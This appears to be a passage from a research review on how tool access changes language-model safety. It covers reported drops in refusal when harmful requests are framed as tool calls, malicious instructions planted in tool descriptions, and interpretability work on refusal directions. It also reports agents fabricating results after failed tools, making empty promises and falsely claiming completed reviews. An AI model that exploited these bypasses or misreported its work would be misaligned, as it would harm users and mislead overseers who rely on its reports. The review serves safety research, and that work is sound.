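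The most closely controlled comparison uses models that read images as well as text. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 such models harmful requests with a picture, such as a photo of someone picking a pocket and a question about how to do it. In one condition, the models could zoom in, read text in the image, label objects or run code on it. The requests were the same with and without these tools, and the same judge model scored the written answers in both cases.

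Every model refused harmful requests less often when it had tools. The share of these requests that models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7's share rose from 20.8% to 25.5%. The instructions differed between the conditions because one set had to explain the tools, but this probably wasn't the cause of the increase. In five commercial models, the increase was 3.8 points with very brief instructions and 4.2 with detailed ones.

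These increases are much smaller than the drops for GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek-Chat. Part of the difference may come from the models, but the tools were also used differently. Zooming in on a photo is harmless, so Takehi and colleagues measured whether using tools makes a model more willing to give a harmful answer, not whether it would carry out a harmful act. In the other studies, the request itself changed form, which may have added to the effect.

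Google's own image agent, a version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in tools, had a failure rate of 48.2%, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary model. The agent is closer to what a customer would use, but Takehi and colleagues couldn't control its tools or hidden instructions, so the cause of the larger gap is unclear.

### Differences between kinds of harm

How much refusal weakens also depends on the type of harm requested. In *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, models complied with more than half of the tool requests involving fraud or discrimination, but still refused most of those involving hate speech. A likely reason is that the harm in hate speech is in the wording, which is still visible in a tool call. A fraudulent payment can use the same function and fields as an honest one, so the model has to recognize the harm from the payment's purpose.

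GAP also found that, with the neutral prompt, the models avoided forbidden calls in only 20% of runs in education and 21% in computer infrastructure, compared with 54% in law and 56% in employment. Yet law accounted for 108 of the 219 gaps under the safety prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that talk of privilege and confidentiality reliably triggers a written refusal without stopping the call. If so, a safety test that scored only text would be especially misleading for legal agents.

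### Where an instruction appears

An experiment on ten open-weight models compared their responses to malicious instructions in the user's message with their responses to such instructions in a tool's description or output. The models were not consistently more compliant when the instructions came through a tool, which suggests that tools do not weaken safety in general. Malicious instructions in tools are a slightly different problem from the ones above, because they may come from a third party and the user may want nothing harmful.

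Five of the models were general chat models, and the other five were models their developers had presented as built for agent work. The general models were much less likely to follow an instruction in the tool material than the same instruction from the user. This gap was 24.2 percentage points smaller for the agent models. Both conditions had the same tools available and used the same scoring.

The position of the malicious instructions within that material mattered even more. Agent models followed 53.3% of those in tool descriptions but only 6.7% of those in tool outputs. For general models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Nine of the ten models followed instructions in descriptions more often, although they could take the same actions in both cases. The models seem to treat a tool's description as guidance and its output as data, which is sensible as long as the description has a trustworthy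 author.

Having tools therefore doesn't simply remove a model's caution. With the same tools, a model can follow an instruction in one part of its context and ignore it in another. For example, an agent model that treats tool descriptions as authoritative may also be very good at ignoring commands in a web page it has just fetched.

Tools still had an effect of their own. When the researchers left the malicious instruction in the user's message and added callable tools, compliance rose from 24.3% to 52.5% in the agent models and from 54.0% to 77.7% in the general ones. Some of that rise may come from the scoring. A fixed rule checked the tool calls, but when there were no tools, a judge model decided whether the text complied, and a check against human labels found that it missed some cases of compliance.

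### How comparable chat and tool tests are

#### Whether the requests match

In *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a language model checked the pairs of requests and judged 98.9% of the expanded set equivalent in meaning, so probably few pairs had different aims. But two requests with the same aim can still differ in how openly they state it. A model that refuses the blunter one may be reacting to the wording. Ruling that out would require comparing the two styles in chat alone.

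The browser study has the opposite problem, because the researchers added details such as a recipient's address to some vague chat requests so that the agent could finish the job. Asking a model to blackmail a particular person is, if anything, worse than asking it for a sample blackmail letter. If the models had responded only to the severity of the request, they should have refused the browser version more often.

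The chat prompts in *Behavior Beyond Text* never mention tools, while the tool prompts name specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording. GAP provides some evidence that naming the tool makes little difference for most models. It ran each scenario with and without the tool's name, and only GPT-5.2 behaved significantly differently, with a safe rate 10 percentage points lower when the request named the tool.

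#### Whether the scores match

Chat tests usually count refusals, whereas tool tests usually count forbidden actions. A model that doesn't refuse doesn't necessarily take a forbidden action, as the figures for Command R show. It may, for example, ask a question or make a harmless call instead.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can affect a result. The researchers told two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, never to transfer more than $1,000 at once in a simulated bank, and used identical prompts with and without tools. Llama broke the rule in up to 85% of runs with tools, depending on the kind of request. But a model without tools can't transfer money, so its rate of forbidden transfers is zero however it responds to the request.

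The fair comparison is between what the models did with tools and what they wrote without them. Llama wrote no advice that broke the rule, so its difference between the two settings is still large. Mistral wrote such advice in up to 18% of text-only runs for some kinds of request, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text. For urgent, high-stakes requests, Mistral's violation rate was 18% both with and without tools. The deployer set the rule, so these violations are better evidence about following a company's limits than about refusing to take part in a crime.

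Scoring can also make a small loss of safety look larger. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a preregistered study from March 2026, tested six leading models directly and inside three kinds of agent software, in 62,808 evaluations. Two kinds changed the safety scores by no more than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task among several model calls, lowered the scores, largely because of how the test measured the answers. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and over-refusal, so the results don't contradict the findings on harmful requests, but they make it hard to defend a general claim that agent software erodes safety.

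#### Whether simulated tools behave like real ones

Almost all of these tools were imitations. GAP's tools returned whatever the model requested, with no login or permission check. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first tool calls but never ran them, so a model could not stop after seeing a result. The imitation websites in the browser study had fewer features than real ones, which may have made harmful tasks easier to complete.

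A model might also behave differently because it expects other safeguards. In one GAP run, Claude identified the request as an attempt to get around its safety guidelines, then tried to read four passwords and access keys anyway. It reasoned that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user was allowed to see them. In a well-secured company that could be roughly true. In most of GAP's runs nothing would have stopped the call, and the model could not tell whether such controls existed.

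Cartagena and Teixeira tested real blocking software around their mock tools. With the neutral prompt, the software reduced by 6 to 31 percentage points the share of runs in which private data reached the model's reply after a forbidden call. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without it, although the experiment was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 points. Such software can limit the damage from a model that doesn't refuse, but only if someone has written a rule for the action the model takes.

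## What changes inside the model when tools are present

When a model refuses less often with tools, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and acted anyway. Two studies from 2026, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues and *Behavior Beyond Text* by Gupta and colleagues, tried to tell these apart by recording the internal calculations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gupta and colleagues had counted unsafe calls and also looked for their cause.

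### Five versions of each request

Rodríguez and colleagues made five versions of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, ranging from plain chat to tool use. The task text stayed the same across versions, while the system prompt, the tools and a closing instruction changed.

The agent framing was a system prompt describing an autonomous assistant that should act by issuing tool calls, but the context contained no tools at that step. Two later versions added the tools but still asked for prose. One kept the full agent prompt, and the other omitted the sentence about issuing tool calls. The table shows refusal rates in percent.

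| Model | Chat | Agent framing | Tools visible, no sentence about calls | Tools visible, full agent prompt | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
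| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, agent framing alone made no real difference. Adding tools while keeping the system prompt and the request for prose the same cut refusal from 96.3% to 39.5%. Removing the sentence about issuing calls raised refusal only to 55.1%, so that sentence explains just part of the drop. Adding the instruction to act lowered refusal from 39.5% to 9.6%. Almost two-thirds of the total decline therefore came before the model was told to act, which a test of only the first and last versions would not have shown.

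The same pattern appeared in the other models. With the full agent prompt, making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total decline in refusals across the eight models. A model's refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict its rate with an instruction to act. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-12B both refused more than 93% of the tasks in chat, but with that instruction they refused 29.5% and 78.0%, respectively.

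The scoring method also differed between the versions with and without tools. A judge model read the answers in the two versions without tools, while software checked for calls to the relevant tools in the other three. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could account for part of the gap. The change in scoring can't explain the differences among the three versions with tools.

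Some of the chat refusals may also have had little to do with harm, because AgentHarm asks for actions that a model can't perform without tools. The researchers did not count an answer as a refusal if it cited only missing tools. But Llama-3.1-8B declined without giving a reason in 65% of its answers to harmful tasks in chat, and it declined about 32% of the harmless tasks. Its 94.1% refusal rate probably includes some refusals that would disappear once the tools were available, even if its assessment of the harm did not change.

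In a smaller test, models received 250 requests to pass on someone's private information. The system prompt prohibited this and was the same with and without tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. The other models also refused less often with tools, although gpt-oss-20b's drop from 34.0% to 29.6% was within the margin of error.

#### One exchange or a whole run

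All of these rates come from single-turn tests. To check whether they apply to longer work, Rodríguez and colleagues also let the models carry out the AgentHarm tasks over several turns and counted the runs that ended in a refusal. The multi-turn rates differed from the single-turn rates by only 6.3 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. Results on individual tasks were also mostly similar, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two tests.

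Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. On the full set of tasks, its refusal rate was 7.5% in one turn and 31.6% over several. Without this model, the average difference would be only 3.8 points. It was also the least competent agent, and only 5.9% of its runs that included a harmful call met every requirement of the task. Its low single-turn refusal rate therefore overstates how much harm it would do as an agent.

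The two tests used different prompts and sets of tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. A run that ended in a refusal could also have included a harmful tool call earlier.

### Directions for harm and refusal

The Assistant Axis came from subtracting one average of a model's activations from another, and the same method works for other properties. If $\mu_1$ is the average activation for prompts that have a property and $\mu_0$ the average for prompts that lack it, the difference-in-means direction is

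$$r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0\rVert}.$$

For a new prompt with activation $x$, the projection $x\cdot r$ measures how far the prompt lies along the direction $r$.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 13 open chat models and subtracted each model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They called the result the refusal direction, because adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

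Later work found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal, such as declining harmful requests or ones that lack information, and each set produced a distinct direction. But pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect, raising both correct refusals and over-refusals. A single direction can therefore be a useful measure of refusal without capturing everything that leads to it.

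Rodríguez and colleagues defined two directions. The harm direction contrasts harmful tasks with harmless ones, and the refusal direction contrasts harmful tasks that the model refused with harmful tasks that it carried out. Most of the models rarely carried out harmful tasks in chat, which left too few examples to estimate a refusal direction there, so the main analysis uses the harm direction. The researchers read the activations at the last position before the reply.

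#### Harm remains readable

To see whether the models still registered harm when they had tools, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how well each direction separated harmful from harmless tasks. They used a score called AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(x_{\text{harmful}}\cdot r > x_{\text{harmless}}\cdot r\big).$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful task has a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

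Directions estimated from chat prompts scored between 0.758 and 0.913 on tool prompts, and directions estimated from tool prompts scored between 0.732 and 0.941 on chat prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chat direction scored 0.947 on chat prompts and 0.809 on tool prompts, compared with 0.892 for a direction estimated from the tool prompts. Although the model refused fewer than one in ten harmful tasks, those tasks could still be told apart from harmless ones fairly well using its activations.

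This is evidence that the model doesn't simply fail to recognize harm. It isn't proof, because information that researchers can extract from activations may not affect the model's decision. The direction could also reflect differences in wording between the harmful and harmless tasks.

### A higher threshold for refusal

The projections onto the harm direction fell when the models had tools. In the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the tool version of a task had the lower projection 81% to 100% of the time. This drop was not specific to harm, so it doesn't show that the model represents a request as less harmful when tools are present. A tool prompt differs from a chat prompt in many ways and shifts the activations in many directions. When Rodríguez and colleagues compared the shift along the harm direction with shifts along 400 random directions, it ranked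 between the 26th and 60th percentiles.

They then compared refusals at the same level of harm. Let $h$ be a task's projection onto a harm direction shared by both formats. The refusal threshold $h^*_f$ for format $f$ is the level at which the model refuses half the time:

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid h=h^*_f,\,f)=\tfrac12.$$

The refusal threshold was higher with tools than in chat. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold lay below the projections of all the harmful tasks, so the models usually refused even the tasks with the lowest projections. With tools, the threshold fell within the range of those projections in every model. The drop in refusal rates with tools was largest for the third of tasks with the lowest projections, at 43 to 98 percentage points, and smaller for the third with the highest.

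The general shift in activations can't explain why the models refused tool requests less often than chat requests at the same projection level. Projections tend to be lower with tools, so a tool request usually has a higher projection in its chat version. Matching by level therefore compares chat requests with tool requests that are, if anything, more harmful.

However, the threshold describes a pattern, and no one has located a corresponding part of the model. Features of the activations that a single projection leaves out may also affect refusal. Some of the gap could also come from the different scoring methods for chat and tools.

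#### Which neurons contribute

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined individual neurons in four late layers. A neuron $j$ with activation $a_j$ and output weights $o_j$ contributes $a_j\,(o_j\cdot r)$ along the harm direction $r$. They calculated how much this contribution differed between harmful and harmless tasks, separately for chat and for tools.

In the dense models, results from two halves of the tasks in the same format had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correlations between chat and tools were only 0.11 to 0.45. The information about harm remained, but largely different neurons contributed to it.

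The researchers then replaced the activations of up to 8,000 selected neurons with their averages for harmless tasks. In all seven dense models, replacing the neurons most specific to tool prompts lowered the harm projection on those prompts more than replacing the neurons most specific to chat did. The reverse was true for chat prompts. Replacing comparable neurons chosen at random also had less effect.

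The same approach gave inconsistent results for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and it did not work in gpt-oss-20b, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The approach also measured harm projections rather than refusals, so it shows that the models represent harm partly differently when they have tools, but not that this difference makes them refuse less.

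Refusals with tools were also more fragile than refusals in chat when the researchers disturbed the prompt or the activations.

### Restoring the weakened signal

Gupta and colleagues use the name conditioned divergence for their main measure, the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools. They had 384 matched triples of harmful prompts for each model. If $\mathcal{T}_R$ is the set of triples that the model refused in chat, the measure for tool version $m$ is

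$$\Delta_m^{\text{cond}}=\frac{\big|\{t\in\mathcal{T}_R:\text{the model makes an unsafe call in version } m\}\big|}{|\mathcal{T}_R|}.$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. In the ordinary tool version, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%.

This measure separates a failure to keep refusing when tools are present from a low refusal rate in chat, but it doesn't make the models fully comparable. Mistral-7B refused only about 167 requests in chat, and these may have been the most blatant ones, which it would also be more likely to refuse with tools.

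Gupta and colleagues then calculated what they call a refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless chat prompts. Rodríguez and colleagues use the same contrast for what they call the harm direction. The average projection onto this direction was lower in the tool version for four of the five models, all except Llama-3.1-70B. In every model, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call, with AUROC scores of 0.76 to 0.86.

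To find out whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, they restored it. They took the activation $x_{\text{tools}}$ for a tool prompt and gave it the projection of the matched chat prompt:

$$x'=x_{\text{tools}}+\big(x_{\text{chat}}\cdot r-x_{\text{tools}}\cdot r\big)\,r.$$

This changes the activation only along $r$. The table shows, in percentages, how many unsafe calls the change prevented (first column) and what the model did instead (next two columns).

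| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Made a safe call | Made no call | Unsafe share of calls still made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 9 | 15 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 6 | 13 | 93 |
| Command R 7B | 34 | 6 | 29 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90 | 3 | 87 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13 | 3 | 9 | 96 |

The weaker signal is probably not the whole cause of the unsafe calls. Restoring it came close to preventing nearly all of them only in Gemma, which had made only about 39. The small effect in Llama is less surprising, because its signal had not fallen significantly.

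When strengthening the direction prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all. That is a good result for a harmful request, but the direction seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Strengthening it for every request therefore also reduced useful work. In Qwen, the strongest push that left the output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful prompts, but it also cut tool use on harmless prompts from 66% to 48%. In Mistral, a gentle push cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing tool use on harmless prompts.

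The direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models. Removing it from the activations lowered chat refusal in Command R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but raised it in Gemma and in Qwen, where it rose from 78% to 94%. Restoring the signal had a limited effect in Qwen, which could mean that the direction misses part of what drives refusal. Gupta and colleagues similarly note that refusal may involve other directions, layers and token positions.

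### Weaker signal or higher threshold

The first study attributes the gap to a higher threshold, while the second attributes part of it to a weaker signal. These explanations are compatible. Both teams found that projections onto essentially the same kind of direction were lower when tools were present. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the size of this drop with shifts along random directions, so the drop may be part of the general change that Rodríguez and colleagues observed.

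A higher threshold would also explain why restoring the signal prevented so few unsafe calls. The experiment raised the signal only to its level in chat. If a model needs a stronger signal to refuse when it has tools, the restored signal would still be too weak for many requests.

Llama-3.1-70B is the only model in both studies. Each team estimated the model's harm direction once from chat prompts and once from tool prompts, then compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.26 in the first study and 0.21 in the second, so both found that tools substantially changed how the model separates harmful from harmless requests. The studies had different results on whether the model's harm projection fell, possibly because they used different prompts and layers.

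Measurements of a model's activations can depend on the token position chosen. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing tokens, they clustered by whether the model would refuse the request.

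Zhao and colleagues also shifted a model's activations for harmless requests and asked it whether each request could cause harm. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not. Both tool studies measured activations at the end of the prompt, so their harm directions probably mix recognition of harm with the coming refusal. Also measuring at the end of the user's request would test more cleanly whether models recognize harm as well with tools as without them.

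### The pull towards a tool call

Neither study explains why tools would raise the threshold, but the format of tool definitions may be part of the reason. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests in chat and 3% in an agent context. The researchers then added the parts of that context one at a time and measured how well a refusal direction derived from chat separated harmful from harmless requests.

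The AUROC was 0.927 in chat and 0.891 with a role description and instructions for using tools. Adding the tool definitions lowered it to 0.740. With ordinary text of similar length, it was 0.916, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

The definitions were in JSON, a structured data format. Rewriting them as plain text with the same meaning raised the score to 0.885. Keeping the JSON but replacing the meaningful words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. The format therefore mattered more than what the tools did, and this held in two other open models. Pushing Llama's activations in the opposite direction to the change JSON had caused raised refusal from 5% to 47.5%. A stronger push mostly produced unusable output.

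The effect may not hold for every model. In another test, Pan and colleagues had four models judge whether a request was safe before acting on it. On average, the models refused 70.6% of harmful requests when the tool definitions were in plain text for this check and 45.0% when they were in JSON. But GPT-5.4 mini refused more often with JSON (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%).

Pan and colleagues suggest that tool-use training has turned this format into a cue to act. Evidence from harmless tasks fits this idea. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks along with a tool. The average probability that the reply would begin with a tool call was 0.85 with neutral wording, but fell to 0.004 when the request was to discuss or explore the code. The instructions on how to format a call alone were enough to create most of the tendency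 to call the tool.

In an agent context, a refusal may therefore have to overcome a strong tendency to call a tool, so a request might have to be more harmful before the model refuses. This remains a hypothesis, since Gong and colleagues did not test harmful requests. Models also sometimes refuse and call the tool anyway, and in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn.

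### Training stage and reasoning

Both main studies used finished models, so they can't show which stage of training created the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues list pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training and tool-use training as possible sources, alone or in combination. Running the five versions on copies of a single model saved after each stage could help identify the source. If the gap first appeared after tool-use training, that would support the idea that tool formats have become a cue to act, whereas the coverage explanation would fit better if the gap was already there after safety training on chat alone. Experiments such as Anthropic's test the coverage explanation more directly by changing the safety data.

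*Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small pilot that trained models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless examples, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful tool calls on new requests fell in some models, but the results for others were inconclusive. This suggests that refusal training in plain text can carry over to tool calls, but not reliably. Each model had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

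It is also unclear whether models that reason at length before answering have the same higher threshold. Gupta and colleagues turned reasoning off, and Rodríguez and colleagues did so where they could, which left only gpt-oss-20b reasoning before it replied. Its refusal rate fell by 20.4 percentage points, one of the smaller declines, but its architecture also differs from that of the other seven models.

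Reasoning seems to reduce harmful actions. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where only a fact on one of the pages revealed the harm. In one set of tasks, a DeepSeek model took the harmful action in 62.7% of runs without reasoning and 39.2% with a high level of reasoning. When the fact appeared in a quoted email, the rates were 87.3% and 60.4%. The agent had opened the page with the fact in every run, so even with extensive reasoning, it often took the harmful action after the evidence had entered its context.

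## Honesty outside short question and answer

Refusal depends on one decision, whether to help, while honesty applies to everything a model writes. A model has to avoid claims it believes are false and admit when it doesn't know something. When it has documents and tools, it also has to report accurately what it found, what it did and what failed.

### Lies and errors

A false statement is a lie only if the model takes it to be false. Researchers can't observe that directly, so some first check whether the model can give the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a user's false claim only if the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks that the model can identify what a customer is entitled to, then has it act as an agent with a business incentive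 to deny the customer's claim.

When an agent describes its own work, the evidence of what it did is already in its context. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that reports an action or level of completion that this evidence contradicts. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent, so an overclaim isn't proof of a lie, as the agent may have lost track of what it did.

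"I don't know" can also misrepresent what a model knows. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models abstained on some questions when the prompt offered an "Unknown" option, then answered about 66% of those questions correctly without it. The paper concludes that the models were biased towards abstaining rather than unable to answer. But random guessing would have scored 50%, so the models may instead have known about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. A clean test of abstention needs questions that the available evidence can't answer.

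### Searches that find nothing

A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none of them contains the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the tool reports a failed search instead. For each of 557 questions, they removed the source articles and any other passage with the answer from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The tool then returned either the best remaining passages or a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information.

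The table gives percentages of these unanswerable questions, averaged over the two question sets. The last two columns show what the agents did after receiving the message.

| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, with message | Wrong, with message | Right from memory, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 57 | 26 | 11 |
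| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 47 | 45 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 5 |

For the two Qwen3 models and Haiku, average abstention rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. These agents could evidently abstain but often didn't treat irrelevant passages as a failed search. With the ordinary tool, 65% of agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, which looks more like error than lying. A warning above the usual passages barely helped.

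When the tool reported a miss, the combined abstention rate of Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They mostly answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. A correct answer from memory isn't a lie, and many users would want it, but the two models were wrong slightly more often than they were right. The automatic scoring somewhat overstates wrong answers, partly because it includes hedged ones. It also has no category for answers openly presented as coming from memory, which would be honest here. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better for these two models, raising abstention to 17.3%. The other three models reached only 32.3% with it, far below their rate with the tool's message.

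#### What the reward paid for

Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained to search, rewarding final answers that exactly matched the correct one. It abstained in fewer than 1% of cases after the message. In 72% of its wrong runs, it reported a finding in its reasoning that it had never seen, in one case after four failed searches in a row. This goes beyond misremembering a fact, because the context showed that the searches had returned nothing.

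The reward gives a simple reason for this behaviour. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average, while "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing is therefore never worse, however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer instead cost $c$ points, answering would pay only when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of one point, the model would earn more by abstaining whenever its chance of being right was below 50%.

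This explanation is plausible, but Chandradevan and colleagues didn't train a second version of Search-R1 with a different reward to test it. Search-R1 also started from an older Qwen model than the other two and ran with its own prompt. The experiment tested only finished models, so we can't infer anything about the rewards used to train Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from their low abstention.

#### The same questions without search

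The experiment gave every agent a search tool, so it can't show whether having one makes a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing honesty in chat and with tools. They asked nine models the same questions with and without search. Half of the questions had no answer, such as who won a World Cup that hasn't taken place.

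The models abstained on 53.6% of the unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it. (The paper gives the first average as 54.7%, which doesn't match its figures for individual models.) Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, though one of them improved slightly. The judge model agreed with human labels 84% of the time, so a difference this small is uncertain. Search also raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%.

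For most of these models, search therefore affected abstention rates much less than tools affected refusal rates in many of the experiments on harmful requests. The models are older, though, and searching an encyclopedia is a mild form of agent work. A model can also still answer from memory when a search fails, but not when a request for a private record fails.

### Tool failures without an error message

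Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for fictional values, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, which never returned anything usable. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value without a warning or gave a false reason for declining, such as a made-up policy.

The overall rate was 14.1%, but it depended heavily on the form of the failure. It was zero when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when the status was "ok" but a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. As with the Qwen agents, the model reported a failure much more reliably when it was labeled as one in the tool result.

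"Dishonest" is too strong a label for some of these responses. It covers invented balances but also answers that repeat the placeholder as if it were the balance. The published rates don't separate the two, even though a user would notice a placeholder much more easily than a plausible number.

Instructing the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering cut the rate to 0.87%. Telling it to check the result, without giving it a failure status to report, left the rate at 6.5%. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so Sethi and colleagues couldn't measure whether the instruction also makes a model report failures after successful calls.

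### Promises and false claims of action

A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" can't keep its promise if it runs only when the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and other later actions. They varied the tools across five setups but didn't tell the models whether they would run again.

The table shows the combined rate of three kinds of failure for four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The failures were promising something the setup couldn't do, claiming to have done something that no tool call had done, and making a feasible promise without the necessary tool call.

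| Setup | Failed responses (%) |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9 |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and document search | 32.8 |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8 |
| Basic tools and memory across sessions | 28.8 |
| Basic tools and a way to pass work to people | 23.7 |

Without tools, 37.2% of all responses contained an empty promise and another 8.7% falsely claimed a completed action, such as having set a reminder. With memory tools, 10.4% contained a false claim, typically that the assistant had saved a preference when it had not called the tool to do so.

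A model that makes an empty promise may be honestly mistaken about its setup. When researchers told the model that it ran only when the user wrote and had no memory of past conversations, its failure rate without tools fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. Ignorance of the setup may therefore explain almost half of these failures, but the rest contradicted information in the context. A false claim to have finished a task is harder to excuse, because the model's own turn contains no tool call that could have done the work.

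The same information made no difference when the model had a scheduler, because it then had to use the tool as well as describe its limits correctly. Firmer instructions to call a tool or admit the limit reduced failures by 40.6 percentage points when the model had no tools, but raised over-refusal by 8.8 points when it had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite replies flagged by a checker reduced failures about as much without tools, and raised over-refusal by only 0.8 points with a scheduler.

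The exact rates are less certain than the differences. The checker sometimes counted a clarifying question as an empty promise, and after allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the rate without tools at 31.5% or more. The researchers also wrote roughly half of the requests, and with no tools these led to failures 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for requests from voice-assistant data.

GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses without tools and made no false claim of action in 5,860 responses across all conditions. It also served as the judge, which makes its result less reliable, but the gap is large. Empty promises seem to be mainly a problem in small models.

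### Work that agents report but didn't do

Newer models still give misleading accounts of longer jobs. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. All the files fit in the models' context windows, and the researchers counted a file as covered if the model had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, the models left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

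Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and 27.5% didn't disclose the gap. The combined share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The researchers chose demanding collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't describe ordinary agent work.

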